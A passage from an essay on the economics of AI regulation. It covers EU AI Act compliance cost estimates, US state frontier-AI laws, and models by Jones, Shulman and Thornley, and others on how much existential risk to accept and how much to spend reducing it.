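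Tech Monitor reported that the European Commission called the estimate "flawed" and that the think tank stood by it. But CEPS (2021), a research institute in Brussels, pointed out that Mueller's figures drew on a study CEPS had done for the Commission. The Commission and the think tank disagreed mainly about which assumptions to use.

Mueller and Commission staff disagreed over whether to count the cost of quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to check its own work. These cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up, and Mueller counted them, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff left them out because most companies that make AI systems already had one. A start-up without such a system has to pay for one, while an established manufacturer may need only small changes. The total also depends on how many AI systems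 count as high-risk. If each costs the same, the total doubles when the share is 10% instead of 5%.

DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, has since estimated that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is about half of Mueller's yearly average of €6.2 billion, even though the association wanted the deadlines postponed and had no reason to underestimate. The association put the cost of EU cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion a year.

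The EU has postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus* (2026), from the trade association ACT, objects that a later deadline doesn't make compliance any cheaper. That is nearly right, because a year's delay lowers the present value of the bill by only 6.5%, even at a 7% discount rate. But *Automated Compliance* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI will make some compliance tasks cheaper, and suggests that rules could be written to take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance. This might suit rules on hiring software, but it would be risky for rules meant to prevent catastrophe, because the AI systems able to do the compliance work might be the ones that most need regulating.

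Costs like these are much harder on small firms. A €400,000 bill for one system would consume 40% of the annual profit of a firm with sales of €10 million and a 10% profit margin. A company with sales of €100 billion and the same margin could pay for ten such systems with 0.04% of its annual profit.

Most of this money has little to do with existential risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the Act does not directly address the danger of human extinction. Rules aimed at that danger would mostly apply to a few frontier developers, so €31 billion is a poor estimate of what those rules would cost.

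### State laws on frontier developers

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 are closer to that kind of regulation. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described both as mainly transparency bills. The version of the RAISE Act then before the governor would have required safety testing and incident reports.

Estimates of what AI laws cost developers are scarce. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, asked large language models to estimate compliance costs. He compared their answers with official estimates for rules such as a proposed federal requirement that AI developers report to the Commerce Department. The official estimate for that rule was 333 hours of work in the first year. Rinehart reports that Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT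 280. He concluded that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs, partly because all three models' estimates also included substantial work in later years.

The first-year figures only weakly support that conclusion. One of the three is below the official estimate, the highest is four times the lowest, and none comes from a company that has done the compliance work. Rinehart later used a similar method for New York's law in AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic*, where he argued that supporters of AI safety laws play down compliance costs.

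Even the highest estimate, 1,140 hours, would cost $228,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, a small sum for a frontier developer. That covers only reporting. A law that made a developer test a model for months, or withdraw it, could cost far more.

Compliance costs from other laws can also be a misleading guide to the cost of regulating advanced AI. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce warns that small Californian businesses face nearly $16,000 a year in compliance costs, and gives the example of a coffee shop owner who might hesitate to use AI. Those costs come from privacy, cybersecurity and related rules, whereas rules on training frontier models would not apply to a coffee shop.

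The AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and universities, said New York's RAISE Act might push company laboratories to move research out of the state or end their work with its universities, but it did not estimate how many would leave. Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that companies had broken voluntary safety commitments because rivals who skipped steps got to market first. If he is right, part of the law's cost is for work that companies had already promised to do.

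### What a society should risk for faster growth

Regulation can do far more harm by delaying a model than by adding paperwork. When the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic in practice had to withdraw it from the public altogether, according to LawAI. Customers lost the difference in value between Fable 5 and the next best model they could use, which a count of compliance hours would leave out. That difference might be large for a few specialists and close to nothing for most people.

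Delaying all advanced AI would be a much bigger decision. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his 2023 working paper, he values a year of American life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. He then supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but might also kill everyone.

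If AI carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and extinction would be a loss worth six years' consumption, the expected loss from each year of AI is 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both probabilities, but the example shows how a small disagreement about risk can reverse the decision.

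At a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should continue with advanced AI until people value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, when the expected loss from extinction equals the gain from growth. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption stops adding to well-being. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society then continues for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

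In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. The largest risk worth taking is δ* = 1 − *U*₀ / *U*₁, where *U*₀ is the value of the future without AI and *U*₁ is its value if AI arrives safely. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If γ is 2 and a year of present-day life is worth 6 units, *U*₀ is 325 and *U*₁ is 341.7, so δ* is 4.9%. The table gives Jones's other results.

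| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because people already have nearly all the utility that consumption can provide. Longer lives raise it a great deal. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years aren't subject to the same limit because they are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy.

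Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%.

The median AI researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster lies between the two results for γ = 2 and 10% growth. At that level of risk, AI is worth having only if it greatly lengthens lives, and nobody yet knows whether it will. Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similarly cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, a government acting for everyone would pay heavily to reduce extinction risk, and might give up the most powerful AI if it could not remove the risk completely. If well-being can grow without limit, the government might instead keep that AI, but it would still pay heavily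 to reduce the risk.

Regulation usually delays AI rather than forbidding it. Jones's second model can be extended to estimate the value lost to a delay, though he does not do this himself. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, waiting a year reduces the value of a safe AI future from 341.7 to about 341.0, or by 0.2%. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the reduction must be about 0.6 points.

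In the previous section's invented example, a regulator with the power to make developers fix flaws removed 0.045 points of risk over a decade. That reduction would justify delaying all advanced AI by about three months, or about four weeks if AI would halve the death rate. A rule that delayed only one company's model would do much less harm, because people could use other models in the meantime.

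### When slower adoption is better

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) focuses on learning, which Jones's basic models leave out. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that society starts out believing there is a 20% chance the technology is harmful, and that if it is, the harm has a 10% chance of coming to light each year. After ten years without a disaster, the estimate falls to about 8%, and after twenty, to about 3%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up adoption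 later. Without regulation, companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage they might cause.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it is growing faster. They assume that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. And when its benefits grow almost as fast as society discounts them, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

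This result supports selective rules. The best policy would tax the technology differently in each sector, but a government that can't manage that can still do good by banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. For example, keeping AI out of the control of power grids while allowing it in drug research would give up far fewer benefits than delaying both.

The case for waiting holds only if society learns equally fast however widely it uses the technology. If people discover the dangers of AI mainly by using it, slower adoption means slower learning. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test, which suggests that at least some dangers show up before wide use. Acemoglu and Lensman discuss harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. Extinction is more extreme than any of these because nobody would be left to learn from it.

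### Benefits that never arrive

Medical implants offer a rare measurement of lost innovation. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. AI makers might react similarly to uncertain legal risks. But fewer patents don't necessarily mean fewer treatments, and some of the missing implants may have been dangerous. Mueller's forecast of a 20% fall in AI investment is another estimate of lost innovation.

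If a rule delays by one year a medicine that would save 10,000 lives a year, 10,000 people die who would have lived. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the loss is $142 billion. A rule that cut the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save many times more lives on average, so it could still be worth that loss. However, the deaths from the delay are much easier to predict than the cut in extinction risk.

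### The cost-benefit objection

The law professor John McGinnis thinks regulating AI to prevent existential risk is not worth the costs. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), he argues that the danger is neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators could not tell which lines of research create it, so they would hold back useful work. He adds that rules in one country might give an advantage to rogue states, and that no international body could verify a worldwide ban. He would subsidise safe AI instead. Druzin and colleagues quote him contrasting the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of agreement that any existential risk exists.

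An AI rule can be worth its cost even if catastrophe is unlikely. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a rule that costs Americans $30 billion in total would break even if it prevented about 2,100 deaths on average. In a population of 340 million, that means lowering each person's risk of death by only about one in 160,000.

McGinnis's point about regulators is stronger, because a rule aimed at the wrong research might not reduce the risk. American and British government testers have since found real flaws in OpenAI's systems, but they were examining working products and safeguards, not judging lines of research. His objection therefore counts more against bans on research than against tests of finished models. It is also compatible with publicly funded safety research, which resembles the subsidies he proposes.

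Druzin and colleagues reject the test itself and rely on the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Cost-effectiveness means choosing the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, which doesn't require putting a price on human survival. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis cites, accepts a version of the principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. According to an article in Lawfare, governments already regulate under uncertainty in areas such as climate change and pandemics, though AI is currently more uncertain than either.

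The precautionary principle is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for proof of harm, but a budget committee needs more. Cost-effectiveness analysis can show which of two AI rules reaches the same level of safety more cheaply, but not what that level should be or whether the money would do more good against pandemics. Druzin and colleagues would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms, including any existential threat. Taken literally, that could block every new model indefinitely and forfeit enormous benefits. The principle's legal force is also uncertain. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of international law.

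### Comparing AI with other risks

NASA spent about $150 million a year on finding and tracking large asteroids, according to an older figure in CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. That is close to the full cost to society, because the search doesn't delay anyone's products and imposes almost no other cost on people outside the programme.

Limits on research with dangerous pathogens are more like AI rules. A requirement to use a more secure laboratory makes experiments slower and more expensive, including some that would have led to a vaccine.

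Such costs can greatly change a comparison based on budgets alone. In the previous section's example, a law that made developers act on the regulator's findings looked almost free. Now suppose the law also costs developers and their customers $1 billion a year for the decade.

| Change | Extra risk removed | Extra budget | Imposed cost | Total cost per 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the budget | 0.005 points | $1 billion | none assumed | $2 billion |
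| Pass the law | 0.020 points | close to zero | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The law now costs two and a half times as much per point as the larger budget. It would be cheaper only if the costs it imposes stayed below $4 billion over the decade, or $400 million a year. In practice, that limit would be somewhat higher, because a bigger regulator would find more flaws, which developers would also have to pay to fix.

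## How large the total should be

In the previous section's example, a law cost society $10 billion over a decade and reduced existential risk by 0.020 percentage points. To judge whether that was worth the cost, a legislature needs to know how much a percentage point of risk reduction is worth. The same value determines the total budget, because a government should fund the programmes that reduce risk most cheaply first and continue until the next reduction costs more than it is worth.

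### A price for a tenth of a point

Shulman and Thornley calculate such a value with the standard methods of American regulators. They suppose that a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five ninths of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save an average of 181,500 lives.

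At $7 million per statistical life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then conservatively assume that the government pays for everything at the start and that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year gives $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10, or $646 billion. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, and their itemised estimates add up to $319.6 billion.

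| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of a $400 billion package |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| 0.1 points, $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% | $412 billion | $1.03 |
| 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

The package passes in every row, but only just in the third, which uses a threshold closer to those for funding medical treatments. The last row uses the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable. Most of its advantage over the first row comes from assuming a cut in risk five times as large, and the size of that cut is the input with the least evidence behind it. Under the first row's other assumptions, a $400 billion package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 points.

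The calculation also omits the package's benefit against ordinary pandemics, which can be estimated without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a similar pandemic cost as much, lowering its yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

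If 0.1 points are worth $646 billion, then 0.01 points are worth about $65 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues' estimates for AI safety research, $10 million to $5 billion per 0.01 points, are far below this limit.

### The break-even point for an AI regulator

By the same figures, a regulator that costs $1 billion must lower the decade's risk by about 0.00015 percentage points, or 1 in 650,000, to be worth the money. Obernolte's $100 million a year for CAISI would come to $1 billion over ten years. If the regulator's rules also cost developers and their customers $50 billion, the total cost is $51 billion and the required reduction is about 1 in 12,700.

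How demanding these targets are depends on the initial size of the risk from AI. The table gives the share of that risk regulation would have to remove to meet them.

| AI risk over the decade | Share to remove, regulator's $1 billion only | Share to remove, with $50 billion of imposed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05% (Ord's estimate, spread evenly) | 0.015% | 0.75% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 7.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 79% |
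| 0.0001% (one in a million) | impossible | impossible |

On Ord's estimate, the policy looks easy to justify whether or not the costs of complying with its rules are counted. If the risk is 0.01%, the regulator would have to remove only a small share of it to justify its own budget, but most of it to justify the costs its rules impose. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should reject even the regulator's budget alone, because removing the whole risk would be worth only about $650 million.

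Part of Ord's estimate covers futures in which people survive but lose control, and the value of a statistical life doesn't measure that loss. Money spent on a regulator that breaks even might also do more good in a vaccine programme that returns ten times its cost.

### How Jones derives the best level of spending

Shulman and Thornley test a package of fixed size, but a country could also ask what amount would be best. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, answers this for AI with a model of one typical person, who has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*.

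Extinction comes at the end of the period with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth *V*, which the factor β discounts to the present. With *u*(*c*) as the well-being from consumption, the person picks the *x* that maximises

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Another dollar of spending costs the well-being that the dollar would have bought, *u*′(*c*). It gains the resulting fall in risk times the value of the future, −δ′(*x*) × β*V*. Spending is at its best level when the cost and the gain are equal:

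*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c*, and writing the risk δ(*x*) out as a separate factor gives

*x*/*c* = [−δ′(*x*) × *x* / δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [β*V* / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)]

If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, then *x*/*c* equals *s*/(1 − *s*), and the condition becomes

*s*/(1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones expresses the value of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, dividing $10 million by the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023 to get about 180. With a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 1.8% of its income.

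### What the full model gives

The elasticity changes as spending grows, so Jones also specifies how the risk responds to money:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that can be mitigated, and α measures how effective the spending is. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it can be mitigated, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that mitigable part. The danger arrives after ten years, and future generations are given no weight. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

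| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% / 2% | 8.3% / 23.2% |
| Mitigable share of 20% / 80% | 5.9% / 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% / 80% of the mitigable risk | 7.2% / 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million / $15 million | 8.3% / 20.2% |
| Danger arrives after 5 / 20 years | 16.9% / 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

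Jones then ran 10 million simulations in which he drew the uncertain inputs at random, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the share of it that can be mitigated anywhere from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the runs and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

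These figures come from a March 2025 draft. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), leaves out the simulation results but keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

### A check in dollars

The draft's percentages seem inconsistent with its own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP. But Jones calculates that removing all of the mitigable risk would be worth only about 60% of one year's GDP, so the country would spend more than twice the most it could gain.

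Even the first few dollars of spending return less than they cost. If each person gives up $560, or 1% of a year's consumption, the risk of extinction falls by about 0.0035 percentage points in the baseline. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $345 per person.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but values life against a single year's consumption to calculate the cost. If both cover ten years, a life is worth 18 periods of consumption instead of 180. The best level of spending then falls to zero in the baseline and in every variation in the table except the last, where it is about 5%. The simulations use the same equations, so their averages are probably too high as well.

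The correction matters less to someone who thinks AI is very dangerous. At a 10% risk of extinction within the decade, the corrected model again gives 15.8% of GDP, because multiplying the risk by ten exactly offsets dividing the value of life by ten.

Spending nothing at a 1% risk is also not a credible answer, because it follows from the assumption that spending a whole year of national income would remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. The first safety projects would probably reduce risk far more per dollar. The estimates by Denkenberger and colleagues imply that AI safety research could remove 0.01 percentage points for about $60 million.

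### Why cheaper safety can mean a smaller budget

Jones's model can be rerun with other prices while keeping his 1% risk, half of which can be mitigated, and his value of life. That value falls from $10 million to about $6.8 million once he allows for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger arrives. For 340 million Americans, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points is then worth $231 billion.

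Let *C* be the cost, in billions of dollars, of removing the first 0.01 points of risk. Each further 0.01 points costs more as the mitigable risk runs out, and the government should stop when the next 0.01 points would cost $231 billion. Over the decade, it should spend a total of 50 × *C* × ln(231/*C*) billion dollars.

| Cost of the first 0.01 points | Best total over ten years | Share of US GDP |
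|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $25 billion | 0.01% |
| $1 billion | $270 billion | 0.09% |
| $10 billion | $1.6 trillion | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | $4.2 trillion | 1.4% |
| More than $231 billion | nothing | 0% |

The best total budget is small when safety is cheap, because a little money removes most of the mitigable risk. It grows as safety becomes more expensive, peaks at about 1.5% of GDP, and then falls to zero once even the first projects cost more than they are worth. A country could therefore agree on the size of the risk and still not know whether to spend $2.5 billion or $400 billion a year.

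Even the smallest positive total in the table, $2.5 billion a year, is 250 times CAISI's appropriation. But that total covers all spending, by anyone, to reduce the risk from AI, including safety research and the costs that regulation imposes.

### The largest estimates

Growiec and Prettner arrive at far higher figures. They ask what share of consumption a government acting for everyone would give up every year, forever, to be certain of a good outcome after AI takes over the main decisions in society. To avoid a 10% chance of extinction when AI takes over, it would give up 87.5%. Even if that chance were only 1%, with another 1% chance fifty years later, it would give up at least 10%.

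These are shares of the income of an extraordinarily rich society. The 87.5% figure depends on the assumption that the economy grows by 30% a year after the takeover. At that rate, people who gave up seven eighths of their consumption would return to their original level in about seven years. A finance ministry in 2026 can't pay for safety out of growth that has not happened.

The figures are also the most that complete safety would be worth, and Growiec and Prettner do not model how much of that safety money could buy. To get the 87.5%, they assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If well-being instead has a ceiling, which they consider more realistic, the government would pay almost everything to avoid extinction, and would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28% in exchange for 30% growth.

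They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The claim that spending should rise is much easier to defend than the percentages, because the world spends close to zero percent of its income on the problem.

### Effectiveness is assumed

None of these calculations measures what the money would achieve. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 and differ only in the things we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. They find this plausible but acknowledge that they don't have space for a full defence.

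Jones shows that his result depends heavily on his assumptions. In his draft, spending falls to zero if the share of the risk that can be mitigated is a fifth of the baseline value, if money is a fifth as effective, or if the risk is a tenth as high. All of these values are well within the range of reasonable disagreement.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000) asked how much Jones had assumed each dollar would reduce the risk. The commenter worried about a government spending $100 billion a year, because many people who work on AI risk already believe that others in the field are making it worse. Jones's equation excludes this possibility because it assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. In practice, money spent in a hurry could fund capability research labelled as safety work, and the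 shortage of qualified staff would limit how much a regulator could use.

### Small risks and large ones

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, so it suits Shulman and Thornley's calculation better than Jones's. Shulman and Thornley value a reduction of 0.055 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,800, in each American's risk of death over the decade. At $7 million a life, this is worth $3,850 per person before discounting, or $385 a year. Many people could pay that without changing how they live.

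Jones starts with a 1% risk, for which the same method implies a payment larger than a year's GDP per person. His model only partly accounts for this, by making each remaining dollar more valuable as people consume less.

Adding up individual deaths may also be the wrong way to value extinction. The economist Danial Lashkari raises this question in his slides on Jones's draft, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more danger for themselves than for humanity, because after an individual death others live on and have children. If so, the official values of a life are too low for extinction.

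Lashkari also asks how a government should choose when it does not know the probabilities. The government might pick the policy that does best under the worst assumptions it takes seriously. This rule would raise spending if the government mainly fears that the risk is high, but could lower spending if it mainly fears that the money will achieve nothing.

### A limit on total cost

Jones uses Covid-19 to motivate his question. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

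That 4% was output lost as people stayed at home, shops closed and travellers cancelled trips. Little of it appeared in any health agency's accounts. The equivalent for AI is the whole cost to society: the regulator's budget, compliance work, safety research and the value lost when products are delayed. Jones's percentages are limits on this total cost, so "1% of GDP", about $290 billion a year, is not a proposed budget for CAISI.

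Suppose a regulator costs $1 billion a year and its rules impose another $20 billion a year in costs. If the limit on total costs is 1% of GDP, the two together use about 7% of it, while the regulator's budget alone uses about 0.3%. A rule that delayed advanced AI for the whole economy could use up the rest without increasing public spending.

Safety spending is also hard to separate from decisions about how fast to develop AI because, as Lashkari points out, most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. He adds that the comparison with Covid-19 is loose, because the deaths and the costs of preventing them were much clearer then. Climate change may be a closer parallel, and he cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting it.

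Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's central point that society should invest significantly in reducing the threat, but notes that he does not say who would do the spending. She suggests that national governments could each act for their own citizens. That would leave some worthwhile programmes unfunded, such as Shulman and Thornley's example of a $1 trillion programme that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

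### Whether future generations should count

All the main results so far include few or no people who do not yet exist. About 80% of the life-years in Shulman and Thornley's calculation belong to Americans alive today. Including later generations can change the total a great deal. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present one, his baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, or from zero to about 5% in the corrected version.

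Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on the premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. That premise would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that accepted it might pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this, and voters would vote it out.

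They also argue that such a government would gain little extra safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and the remaining ones are weaker. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25.

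Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as present citizens are willing to pay, but refuges could still receive $1.65 billion a year if Americans would contribute $5 each. People who care about the distant future are free to persuade others to pay more. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that nearly wipes out humanity, rose from 23% to 50% when the question prompted them to consider long-term consequences.

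Ord objects that concern for future generations need not lead to extreme policies. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens, just as people who value foreigners' lives equally rarely want to give away most of their country's income. Many moral traditions also regard extinction as especially bad for reasons other than the number of future lives, such as a duty to earlier generations to keep humanity going. Under Ord's own moderate proposal, the world would spend at least 100 times as much on existential risks as it did when he wrote *The Precipice*, and perhaps 1% of its income in the long run.

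Shulman and Thornley reply that they are criticizing the argument from the enormous number of possible future lives. They agree that other arguments avoid its extreme conclusions, but say a government can't use these to decide how much risk reduction to require for each $1 billion. This is a fair point about budgeting, because Ord's 1% target sounds sensible but isn't based on a rule for deciding whether 0.5% or 2% would be better. Cost-benefit analysis does supply a rule, but the range of totals above shows that it gives little guidance when nobody knows what the money achieves.

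The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that reducing existential risk has the enormous value implied by the argument from future lives. Suppose every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *f* × *v*, whatever the value of *r*. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only the value of one century, because every later century would still have the same risk.

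If the risk is 17% in every century, humanity can expect about 4.9 more centuries, and eliminating the risk in this one raises that to 5.9. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% per century after this one, humanity can expect 830 centuries, and eliminating this century's risk adds another 170. The very large values claimed for reducing risk now therefore depend on the risk falling soon and staying low for a very long time, which Thorstad thinks advocates have not shown.

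Some people expect the risk to fall, because they see advanced AI as a single dangerous transition that humanity either survives or does not. If they are right, it is wrong to model the risk as constant, and the distant future deserves much more weight. Ministers can ignore most of the distant future if Thorstad is right, but they would still have to answer Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which rests mainly on the lives of people alive today.

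## How to divide the total among the risks

Once a government has set a total, it should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each danger prevents the same amount of expected harm. Suppose the last million dollars spent on pandemics prevents twice as much expected harm as the last million spent on nuclear war. Moving a million from nuclear war to pandemics would then make people safer without raising the total, and the government could keep moving money until the last million spent on each prevented the same amount. A danger should get nothing if its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

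Governments are often a long way from this. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, while the median measure to control toxins cost $2.8 million. At those prices, moving $2.8 million from toxin control to medicine would have lost one year of life and saved 147. The figures are three decades old and describe typical measures rather than the next one a government could fund, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

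### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, although the risks are close to Ord's estimates converted to a decade. Spending *x* billion dollars a year on a danger throughout the decade removes this many percentage points of risk:

*r* × *m* × (1 − *e*^(−*x*/*k*))

Here *r* is the decade's risk without the spending, *m* is the share of that risk that spending can mitigate, and *k* sets how slowly returns diminish. Each additional *k* billion dollars a year removes about 63% of the remaining mitigable risk. Jones's formula for AI risk has the same form.

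| Danger | *r* | *m* | *k* | Most that money can remove | Return on the first dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.0% | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 points | 0.150 points per $ billion |
| Pandemics | 0.3% | 0.6 | 10 | 0.18 points | 0.018 points per $ billion |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.2 | 5 | 0.10 points | 0.020 points per $ billion |

The marginal return is (*r* × *m* / *k*) × *e*^(−*x*/*k*), which starts at the figure in the last column and falls as spending rises. The first dollars spent on AI remove 7.5 times as much risk as the first spent on nuclear war. AI should therefore get all the money until its return falls to 0.020, the starting return for nuclear war, at 2 × ln(7.5), or $4.0 billion a year. Nuclear war then gets a share, and pandemics follow once the total reaches about $4.8 billion. With $10 billion to spend, the three returns are equal at about 0.013 points per billion.

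The next table gives the best division under several assumptions, in billions of dollars a year. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Budget and assumptions | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.0 billion | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 billion | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| $50 billion | 9.6 | 26.6 | 13.8 |
| $10 billion, AI risk of 0.1% | 0.8 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| $10 billion, *k* of 20 for AI | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
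| $10 billion, nuclear risk of 0.01% | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 |

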